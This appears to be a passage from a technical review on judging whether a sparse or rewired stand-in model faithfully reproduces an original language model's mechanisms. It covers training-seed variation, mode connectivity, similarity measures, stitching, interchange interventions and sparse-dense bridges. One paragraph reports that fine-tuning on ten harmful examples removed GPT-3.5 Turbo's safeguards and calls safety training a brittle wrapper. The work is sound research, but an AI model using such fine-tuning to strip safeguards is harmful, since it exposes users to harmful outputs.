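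The split is clearer in networks trained to sort. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers, usually 16 at a time. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All sorted perfectly and reached a loss near zero. When the team removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while nearly all the others got almost every sequence wrong.

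Only the networks that relied on both layers also sorted sequences much longer than any in training. Numbers are packed more closely together in longer sequences, and the one-stage networks could not sort runs of consecutive integers even in short sequences. Such runs are so rare among random 16-number sequences that the failure barely raised the loss. The team could steer training towards either kind of network by changing the relative scale of the starting weights in different layers.

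More complicated solutions don't always generalize better. When the task was to find the smallest number, the one-stage networks did better on long sequences. The two-stage sorters also didn't all work the same way. A minority relied on the second layer even when the next number was only one higher.

### What recurs from one network to the next

These cases show that networks with equal loss can use different methods. They don't establish how often this happens in practice, and much of the evidence from language models is more encouraging.

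In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished a strong and a weak version of the idea that networks converge. Strong universality means that similar training produces the same features and circuits, while weak universality means that networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. They tested the idea on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two reorderings of five objects into one.

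In the method they describe, a network represents each reordering a as a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. It then scores each candidate c by

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. There are several suitable families of matrices. The simplest uses only 1 and −1, to record whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the others use larger matrices.

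All the networks that Chughtai and colleagues analysed, across seven groups and two architectures, appeared to use this method. But in 50 runs on the same task, the networks differed in which families of matrices they learned, and how many. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the weak claim is disputed. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others later reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions on reorderings and found a different method, based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with ablations, and when they replaced some neurons' outputs with the values their theory predicted, the loss fell by 70 percent. Since a second team still interpreted such networks differently, even one small model's algorithm can be hard to establish,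 which suggests caution about any claim that two models share one.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John task described earlier. In its circuit, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

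The heads that did these jobs changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. On another task, a head that finds the next item in a sequence faded late in training while a different head took over. The three-step method still stayed the same. Each step was tested by ablating its heads and dividing the effect by that of ablating everything that could feed the same later step. These ratios were generally above 50 percent and did not shift dramatically at any checkpoint. The larger models used much the same method, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others had.

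Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that all their models came from one family. Their tasks were simple enough for small models to perform, and most circuits that researchers have studied also perform such tasks.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether individual attention heads recur across training runs. They trained up to 50 copies of each small architecture from different starting weights, plus five copies of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.7 in a middle layer. Matches were worse on longer prompts, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to be the more important ones. The residual stream varied much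 less than the heads. Switching to an optimizer that handles weight decay differently made the heads considerably more stable, so a training choice with little effect on performance can affect how well circuits match.

Two networks can also carry the same information in different directions of their internal space. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three small transformers, trained from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves at random among four states. In each one, a three-dimensional subspace was necessary and sufficient for the task. The three subspaces barely overlapped, lying at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another, but they encoded the same dynamics up to a change of coordinates. A finding expressed in one such network's coordinates therefore has to be converted to another's before it applies there.

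Training runs don't always produce the same circuit, even on a task that seems to have a standard solution. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that most training runs on a bracket task led to one circuit, but one run reached comparable accuracy with the specialised attention in a different layer. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each. They found very consistent training phases and linguistic representations, but only moderate agreement on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. They didn't examine circuits, so the similarities in training don't show whether the models reach their answers by similar steps.

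Some apparent differences between circuits come from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeated an automated circuit search three times on the same model under each of five input conditions. In Pythia-70m, 82 percent of the edges shared by all five conditions appeared in all three searches, while 87 percent of the edges found under only one condition appeared in just one search. The edges shared by all five conditions, used alone, gave the right token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did, depending on the model. Before concluding that a rewired model uses a different circuit, a researcher should therefore run the search several times on the original to see how much the resulting circuits vary.

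### Starting from the original's weights

A rewired model made by fine-tuning has an advantage over all these independently trained networks, because it begins as a copy of the original. One way to ask whether it has stayed close is to look at the loss between the two sets of weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, the straight path between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

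Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. When a loss-matched pair is connected, no model on the path has a higher loss than the two endpoints. A rise above the interpolated loss is called a barrier.

A barrier can appear even between two networks that compute the same thing by the same steps. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the computation, but halfway between the two versions every weight is 0, so the output is always 0. Researchers therefore try to match up the neurons of the two networks before they draw the path between them.

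In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) related such paths to how models make predictions. They trained some image classifiers on small photographs with an added box whose position gave away the label, and others on the photographs alone. Only the first group relied on the boxes. The team found low-loss curved paths between the two kinds of classifier but no low-loss straight path, even after matching neurons. They concluded that two models use dissimilar mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for such symmetries.

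A loss barrier between two models suggests that they work differently, but the absence of a barrier doesn't show that they work alike. A curved low-loss path is even weaker evidence that they do. Lubana and colleagues count two models as having similar mechanisms if the same changes to an image, such as a new background, leave their loss unaffected. By that definition, two correct sorting programs would be similar whatever their intermediate steps, so the definition tests which information a model relies on and reveals little about its algorithm.

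Rewired models are also harder to connect to their originals, because a path through weight space needs the same architecture at both ends. For the sparse-attention GPT-2, the path would have to start from a copy of the original that the random gates had already disturbed, so any loss barrier along it would be hard to interpret.

Ordinary fine-tuning often produces a model with a straight low-loss path back to its starting point. Lubana and colleagues think this explains why an image classifier can keep relying on a misleading cue after fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning does not guarantee such a path, since some of the BERT models in the previous section started from the same weights but ended up in separate basins.

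Studies of fine-tuned language models mostly suggest that fine-tuning preserves the original model's circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared how the 7-billion-parameter Llama and versions of it fine-tuned for other purposes, including arithmetic, keep track of which object is in which box. All of them used primarily the same circuit. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled information about the correct object's position better. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used artificial tasks for which the model's abilities before fine-tuning were known. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed when the ability appeared in the output, and a little further training brought a hidden ability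 back.

Behaviour can change much faster than this suggests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also made chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests, though to a lesser extent. Biderman and colleagues cite this among several signs that safety training is brittle.

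The two sets of findings are consistent if safety training is itself something like a wrapper. Fine-tuning could then change whether a model refuses a request while leaving its knowledge and basic skills in place. A fine-tuned stand-in would be more trustworthy for studying how the original tracks objects than for studying what it refuses to do, though refusals interest safety researchers more. This is an inference from separate experiments on different models, so researchers should test it on the stand-in they plan to use.

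### Why rewiring is a harder case

Ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to replace a mechanism that already works. Suppose L is the loss and R measures whatever the rewiring is meant to reduce, such as the number of open attention edges. The two kinds of training minimise

ordinary fine-tuning: L(θ)

rewiring: L(θ) + μR(θ), with μ > 0

If the original is already close to a minimum of L on the training text, ordinary fine-tuning has little to correct, and a circuit that contributes to good predictions tends to survive. Rewiring adds a second term, R, which still has a slope at that point. Training then moves the weights towards lower R, most easily in directions where L stays nearly flat. A circuit with few edges has a lower R than one that does the same job with many, so training can replace an old circuit with a simpler one without changing the loss. Lubana and colleagues found curved paths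 of low loss between models that rely on different information, so a gradual change that keeps the loss low throughout doesn't prove that the mechanism survived.

Lubana and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that uses the lack of a straight low-loss path to move a classifier away from its old mechanism. In their synthetic tests, it reduced reliance on misleading cues more than other recent methods did. So a model that starts from the original's weights can still lose the original's mechanism if the training objective discourages it.

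The nearest evidence on a milder kind of pressure is *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on modular addition with 31 numbers and changed how training divides the learning signal among neurons. Under standard training, neurons that receive a weak signal end up nearly unused. Giving every neuron a signal of equal size spread the computation from the equivalent of about 154 neurons to about 254, out of 256. All the networks used the same circle-based method, and the training loss stayed within a few percent. Mean test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

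The team then applied the change to networks that had already learned the task. They copied each network, then kept training one copy under the old rule and the other under the new one. The equalized signal spread an existing circuit over more neurons without lowering test accuracy.

This is mildly reassuring about algorithms, but it also shows that findings about components may not carry over even when the algorithm does. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the standard networks were nearly unused, so deleting one would do almost nothing, whereas the equalized networks had hardly any such neurons. The equalized networks tolerated random deletions better, but the standard ones learned a related task, subtraction, about twice as fast. The pressure here was also gentle compared with sparse-attention training, since it never penalised the old circuit for having too many connections.

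A sharper experiment would start with a network like Model B and slowly lower its attention rate to zero while training keeps its accuracy at 100 percent. At each stage, researchers could run the two tests from *The Clock and the Pizza* to see whether the network's method changes and whether its accuracy shows any sign of the change. A similar experiment on the sorting networks could gradually increase a penalty on the second attention layer.

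### What a fine-tuned control can separate

A rewired model differs from its original for at least two reasons: extra training and a changed structure. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia swapped functions during ordinary training, so extra training alone could change how a model works. A fine-tuned control, which gets the same extra training but keeps its original structure, shows how much would have changed without the rewiring.

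For any measurement M, such as the effect of ablating one head, the difference between the rewired model and the original splits into two parts:

M(rewired) − M(original) = [M(control) − M(original)] + [M(rewired) − M(control)]

Suppose ablating a certain head lowers the score for the right answer by 2.0 in the original, 1.4 in the control and 0.5 in the rewired model. Of the 1.5 drop in the head's effect between the original and the rewired model, 0.6 comes from extra training. The other 0.9 comes from the rewiring, either directly or by changing how the extra training went. Without the control, a researcher would attribute the full 1.5 to the rewiring.

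The comparison is only fair if everything else matches. The control needs the same text in the same order, the same number of steps and the same optimizer settings, because Bali and colleagues and Sager and colleagues both found that such settings affect internal structure. If the rewired model was trained with a distillation term that kept its predictions close to the original's, the control should be too.

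One control is also too few. The BERT models learned quite different rules even though they differed in little more than the order of their training examples. With several controls and several rewired models, a researcher can see whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the variation within each.

The control doesn't show which part of the rewiring was responsible. In the sparse-attention method, either the random gates or the penalty on edges could displace a mechanism. A second control with the gates but no penalty would help to separate their effects.

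A rewired model that closely matches the control may still be unfaithful to the original, because both may have moved away from it in the same direction, for example by adapting to new text or losing a tendency to refuse. The researcher wants to explain the original, so they still need to compare the rewired model with it to decide whether a finding carries over. If the two differ, the control helps show whether a gentler rewiring method or less additional training is more likely to fix the problem.

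## Comparing internal representations

Researchers can quickly compare a rewired model with its original or a fine-tuned control by running both on the same text and comparing their activations, the internal values that each layer produces. This comparison gives one similarity score per layer and doesn't require a hypothesis about any circuit. The score's meaning depends on which differences the measure ignores.

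### Two tables of activations

Similarity measures compare two tables of activations, one from each model, recorded on the same n tokens. At a given layer, the original's table X has one row per token and one column per dimension of the layer. The rewired model's table Y has rows for the same tokens. Researchers usually subtract the mean from each column before comparing the tables.

Row 5 describes the same token in both tables, but column 5 may hold different information, since training can store the same information in different neurons or spread it across several. A similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences between the columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates, including reordering the columns, rotating the whole space, multiplying the table by a constant, and applying any invertible linear transformation,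 which can also stretch some directions more than others.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, aimed to ignore all of these, along with constant shifts, on the grounds that the next layer's weights could undo any such change without affecting the output. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that this ignores too much. If a table has at least as many columns as rows, an invertible transformation can usually turn it into any other table of the same size, so the score becomes meaningless. Scale also affects training, because gradient descent tends to learn first from the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues preferred to ignore only rotations (including reflections and reorderings) and overall scale.

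### Three measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

ρᵢ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

The similarity score is the average of the ρᵢ. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then applies CCA to the directions that remain.

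Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes from listing how similar each model makes every pair of tokens and comparing the two lists. It is 1 if the tables differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

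Procrustes distance rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If researchers first scale both tables to a norm of 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

All three measures ignore rotations, which is a problem if the finding concerns particular neurons. Training a model with sparse weights may line up its features with individual neurons, which is part of why it is readable. If a neuron in the rewired model responds only to opening brackets, a perfect CKA score doesn't imply that any single neuron in the original does the same. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also points out that feeding transformed activations to the unchanged later layers can greatly alter the loss, even when the similarity score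 stays perfect.

SVCCA also ignores the scale of each direction it retains. This is a drawback for a model without normalisation layers, because removing the layers may change the scale of its activations. Kornblith and colleagues found differences in scale between the attention and MLP parts of transformers that CCA did not capture.

### A direction that the scores miss

Suppose the original's activations at some layer vary in two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. The rewired model keeps the first exactly and loses the second. Leaving out a factor that cancels, XᵀX has diagonal entries of 100 and 1, YᵀY is 100, and YᵀX has entries of 100 and 0. Then

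CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores stretching of single directions | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.99995 (1 is identical) |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes, if it keeps the same directions | 1 (1 is identical) |
| Procrustes, norms set to 1 | yes | yes | no | 0.0099 (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) |

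The first direction holds 99.01 percent of the variance, so SVCCA with the usual threshold discards the second before the comparison and gives a perfect score. Procrustes distance is more sensitive than CKA here, but most readers would still take a distance of 0.0099 to mean that the representations were nearly identical.

The lost direction may still control a behaviour. A value that is 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 1, but it could be the signal that makes the model refuse a harmful request. On those rare inputs it is as large as a typical value in the first direction, but the scores depend on its variance over all inputs, which is small.

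A researcher who knows which direction matters can test it separately. If u is that direction in the original, the share of its variation that the rewired model's activations can predict is

R²(u) = 1 − min over w of ‖Xu − Yw‖² / ‖Xu‖²

In the example, R² is 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. Pooling the two would hide the loss again, because the pooled R² weights each direction by its variance and comes to 0.99. A regression on thousands of columns can fit noise, so researchers should fit the weights w on some tokens and calculate R² on others.

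### Tests of the measures

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could match the layers of ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for the best version of SVCCA. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

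A measure does well on that test if it ignores differences between training runs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also tested whether measures respond to damage. They deleted principal components, which are directions ranked by variance, from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained with different seeds. They also tracked how accurately a simple classifier could read a sentence's sentiment from what remained. Its accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50.

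| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then | Correlation with differences on HANS | Correlation with differences on a numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the first table. It responded to damage soonest, but it gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERT models with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes as the most consistent overall. They explain CKA's weakness with a simplified case in which two representations vary along the same directions by different amounts. In that case, CKA depends on products of squared singular values,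 so the directions with the most variation dominate.

The last two columns show rank correlations between distance and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The HANS column uses the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned from the same weights. Ding and colleagues measured the distances between these models on familiar sentences, and those distances partly predicted which models would differ on HANS. The models in the numerical test also differed in their pretraining seeds, and their distances predicted almost nothing. A fine-tuned stand-in is closer to the HANS models, which is mildly encouraging, but a correlation of about 0.5 is far too weak to replace direct tests on unfamiliar inputs.

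Researchers can also change CKA scores with little change to what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA scores between its own layers towards a chosen pattern. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, or make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. With linear CKA, accuracy was 85.9 percent before retraining and between 85.3 and 85.7 percent afterwards. Anyone who adds a CKA term to a rewired model's training objective should therefore validate the model with something other than CKA.

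CKA can also fall without any deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues prove that if two large tables are identical except for one row, moving that row far enough away drives CKA close to zero. In a language model, one token with an unusually large activation could have this effect, and calculating the score with and without the largest rows would help detect it. CKA can be misleadingly high too. In early layers, a properly trained classifier scored as similar to an untrained one and to one trained on random labels, although their filters looked completely different.

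*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison, running 24 similarity measures through six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks, and no measure did well on everything.

In the test most relevant to a stand-in, misleading shortcuts were added to the training data so that some groups of models learned to rely on the shortcuts more than other groups did. A good measure should rate models in the same group as more alike than models in different groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for one set of image classifiers but only 0.38 for BERT models trained to judge movie reviews. The best measures, which compare each input's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64 on the same BERT models. So even the top-ranked measure for language can miss differences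 in the information models use. The benchmark used only the last hidden layer of models trained for classification, and the ranking may differ for other layers or other kinds of model.

### Stitching two models together

Model stitching compares two networks by joining them. Researchers take the first l layers of model A and the later layers of model B, with a small trained map s in between:

output = B₍after l₎( s( A₍up to l₎(x) ) )

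For a transformer, s could be a linear map, s(h) = Wh + b. Only s changes during training. If the joined network performs about as well as B, a simple map can turn A's activations at that layer into something B's later layers can use.

Good performance doesn't show that the two models computed that layer's representation in the same way. The two machines described earlier multiply 14 by 23 by different methods, but both get 322, so stitching them together at that point would work perfectly. Good performance also doesn't show that A's later layers use the information as B's do.

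Recent results suggest that a successful stitch may show even less about how similar two networks' representations are. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale digits. They then trained a stitch between the two on the colour patches, assigning each colour a digit. Although the patches contained no digits, the joined network was 100 percent accurate, compared with 99 percent for the digit classifier on its own task.

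The same team stitched a classifier for ten kinds of photographed object to the last layer of a birdsong classifier. The stitched model scored 88.4 percent, while the birdsong model scored 78.0 percent on birdsong. The team also replaced the first model with clusters of random noise and stitched these into a classifier of everyday photographs. Accuracy was between 96.6 and 100 percent from the third block of layers onwards.

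Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because both sides sort their inputs into well-separated clusters. The map only has to send each cluster to a place that the second model already maps to the desired label, such as the cluster for red to the place for 0. A language model has to predict a distribution over its whole vocabulary in every context, which should be harder to do by relabelling clusters. This is a guess, because their experiments did not include language models.

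The usual training objective adds to the problem because it scores a stitch only on the final output. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitches trained this way can make a layer look more similar to other layers than to itself, because they produce activations unlike any the second model normally receives. The paper recommends training the stitch to reproduce the second model's own activations, by minimising ‖s(X) − Y‖².

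*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that standard stitching overlooks which changes in the input each model ignores, and proposes a version that accounts for them. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as another check. If that also works well, the stitching map itself must have learned much of the task.

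A fine-tuned stand-in starts with the original's coordinates and usually keeps the same width, so a researcher can join the two models without a map and measure the KL divergence from the original's predictions. Success in this stricter test would be stronger evidence of compatibility, because no trained map could have supplied what was missing. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the coordinates may only have rotated. Even if a trained map also fails, a better one may exist. Trained bridges between two models need similar checks.

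### Layers, inputs and baselines

The residual stream accumulates every layer's output, so it can look similar in two models even when a layer contributes something different in each. Kornblith and colleagues saw a related pattern in image networks that also add each block's output to a running total. The totals were similar from block to block, but the values inside the blocks did not resemble them. This is a reason to compare the output of each attention and MLP component as well as the stream, especially in the layers where the claimed circuit operates.

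As with outputs, researchers should score similarity separately on the inputs the claim is about. They should also test unfamiliar inputs, since two models may represent one dataset similarly and another differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how well similarity carried over from one dataset to another depended mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture or size. A rewired model usually keeps the original's main objective, so there is some reason to expect its similarity to the original to carry over.

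The number of tokens also affects CKA. For two tables of independent random noise, each with n rows and p columns, the ordinary CKA estimate is about p/(p + n). With 4,096 columns, the width of OLMo-7B's residual stream, that is 0.95 for 200 rows and 0.04 for 100,000. The error should be smaller for real activations, which usually vary mainly along fewer directions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that one method for identifying copied language models uses 200 inputs, and finds that a bias correction removes most of the false similarity.

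*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends shuffling the rows of one table to see what score chance alone would give. Researchers also need to report which version of CKA they used, because *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that different versions give different values on the same data.

The score then needs to be compared with scores from models whose relation to the original is known. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much similarity comes from the design and the inputs. As with outputs, a stand-in trained from scratch should be compared with the original retrained from another seed. A fine-tuned stand-in needs a stricter control, the original fine-tuned without the rewiring. If several of these fine-tuned controls have a CKA between 0.997 and 0.999 and the stand-in has a seemingly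 high 0.95, the rewiring has changed the layer far more than extra training did. A stand-in that matches the controls may still have lost a low-variance direction.

### What high and low scores support

A score well above the untrained baseline and close to the controls is evidence that the two models' main patterns of variation at that layer are similar on the tested inputs, apart from differences the measure ignores. That is a good reason to look in the original for a feature found in the stand-in, but it doesn't show that the two models compute the feature in the same way or use it for the same purpose.

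A low score is worth investigating because it may come from a few extreme tokens or a harmless shift of one group of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can fall short of a perfect score even when two models rank the distances between all pairs of inputs in exactly the same order. Procrustes distance, scores for separate directions and a plot of the activations can help show what changed. Davari and colleagues likewise advise using several measures. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that if the outputs also differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Scores for each layer can then show where to start looking.

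Neither kind of score shows which activations cause the output. Attention patterns don't either. *Surrogate Fidelity* found that they agreed closely between open models but predicted almost nothing about which parts of the input mattered. To find out whether a feature does the same job in both models, researchers have to change it in each and compare the effects.

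## Intervening on both models to compare their mechanisms

Two networks that use the same mechanism should respond in the same way when researchers intervene on them. A stronger test of a stand-in is therefore to make corresponding changes in both models and compare the effects on their outputs.

As before, M is a measure of the output. If c is a change to the model or its input, its effects on the original O and the rewired model R are

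E_O(x, c) = M(O on x) − M(O on x with c)

E_R(x, c) = M(R on x) − M(R on x with c)

If the rewired model is faithful on a task, the two effects should be close across many inputs and many changes. A high correlation isn't enough. If three changes have effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2 in the original and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.04 in the rewired model, the correlation is perfect but the rewired model understates every effect fivefold. The changes should include some that do nothing in the rewired model, because the parts they alter may matter in the original. Fine-tuned controls again show how much difference to expect without any rewiring.

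The hard part is deciding which changes to the two models correspond. Deleting a sentence from the prompt is the same change for both, but switching off the fifth head of the third layer in both may not be, since training can move a function from one head to another. Researchers therefore need to match internal states by what they do, mostly using interchange interventions.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

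*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two-digit addition as an example. Suppose a language model adds the way children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, notes whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0, so someone who used that carry by mistake when working through 27 + 64 would get 81.

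An interchange intervention uses activation patching to cause this mistake inside the network. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from a run on the source prompt, 18 + 11, which has no carry, into a run on the base prompt, 27 + 64, which has one. If the model answers 81 instead of 91, those activations behave as the carry should. A competent model would almost never answer 81 without the intervention, so ordinary inputs can't provide this test.

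An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the algorithm's variables can be paired with parts of the network's internal state so that corresponding swaps in the two always produce matching outputs. This provides an experimental test of Buller's idea of strong equivalence, though by a looser standard, since much of the network's activity may have no counterpart in the algorithm. Researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

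Networks rarely keep a variable such as the carry in a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation φ of a layer's activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates of its own. The swap is then

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

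Here φ is the *alignment map*. Training adjusts φ to make the swaps succeed and does not change the network's weights. The coordinates that are not swapped keep their values from the base prompt. Some of them may hold activity that has no effect on behaviour, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a separate subspace for that activity.

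A researcher can compare two models by testing the same algorithm in each, or by swapping values between them directly. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) learns one rotation for each network, so that a value recorded in one can replace the corresponding value in the other. For example, suppose the rewired model runs on 18 + 11, which has no carry, and its carry value is inserted into the original model as it computes 27 + 64. If the original then answers 81 instead of 91, it can use the rewired model's carry in place of its own. Ordinary stitching transfers everything in the layer, so it can't isolate one variable.

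### Building a sparse model with bridges to a dense one

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built this kind of translation into the training of a rewired model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They used Python code to train the weight-sparse transformers mentioned earlier, which keep only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with all the weights in use and lowered the number allowed over roughly the first half of training. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if it became useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The team also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of those at each location.

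With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, the first MLP layer writes two signals at the opening mark. One records that a quotation mark is there, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the second signal determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections.

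That circuit belongs to a model trained from scratch, so it may not explain how an existing dense model works. The team therefore trained additional sparse models together with *bridges* to a dense one. Each attention layer and MLP layer has a bridge before it. At point i, an encoder fᵢ converts the dense model's activations hᵢᵈ into the sparse model's form, and a decoder gᵢ converts the sparse model's activations hᵢˢ back. Both apply a linear map, and the encoder then keeps only the largest values.

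On top of the ordinary loss on text, training minimises three further terms. The first is a reconstruction error, where NMSE is a normalised mean squared error:

L_rec = Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)]

The other two come from hybrid passes, which begin in one model and finish in the other:

L_dense→sparse = Σᵢ KL(yᵈ ‖ output of the sparse model from point i on, given fᵢ(hᵢᵈ))

L_sparse→dense = Σᵢ KL(yᵈ ‖ output of the dense model from point i on, given gᵢ(hᵢˢ))

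Here yᵈ is the dense model's prediction. A four-layer transformer has eight attention and MLP parts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose each part from one model or the other. The hybrid terms are designed to cover the 14 combinations that switch models exactly once. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all the combinations and regard their version as a first approximation.

These terms constrain the mechanism much more than a loss match does. If the bridges work well on some text, the two models' states correspond before and after each attention or MLP part, so any difference in method must be confined to a single part. Olah made a similar argument for replacement layers. But this correspondence is again a training objective, and it is limited by the remaining errors and the training text. A rare signal that adds little to the squared error or the average KL divergence could still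 be lost.

### Steering the dense model through a bridge

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues chose a channel in the sparse model, changed it, and translated the change into the dense model. Suppose channel c has the value a_t at token t when the prompt opens a string with a double quotation mark, and a′_t when it opens with a single one. The change to the dense model's activations at that token is

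Δh_t = s × r × (a′_t − a_t) × g_c

where g_c is the row of the decoder for channel c, r corrects for the two models' different scales, and s is a steering strength between 0 and 1.

The first demonstration used the channel that records the type of quotation mark, at the input to the last attention layer. The dense model received a string that opened with a double mark, and its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as the steering strength increased.

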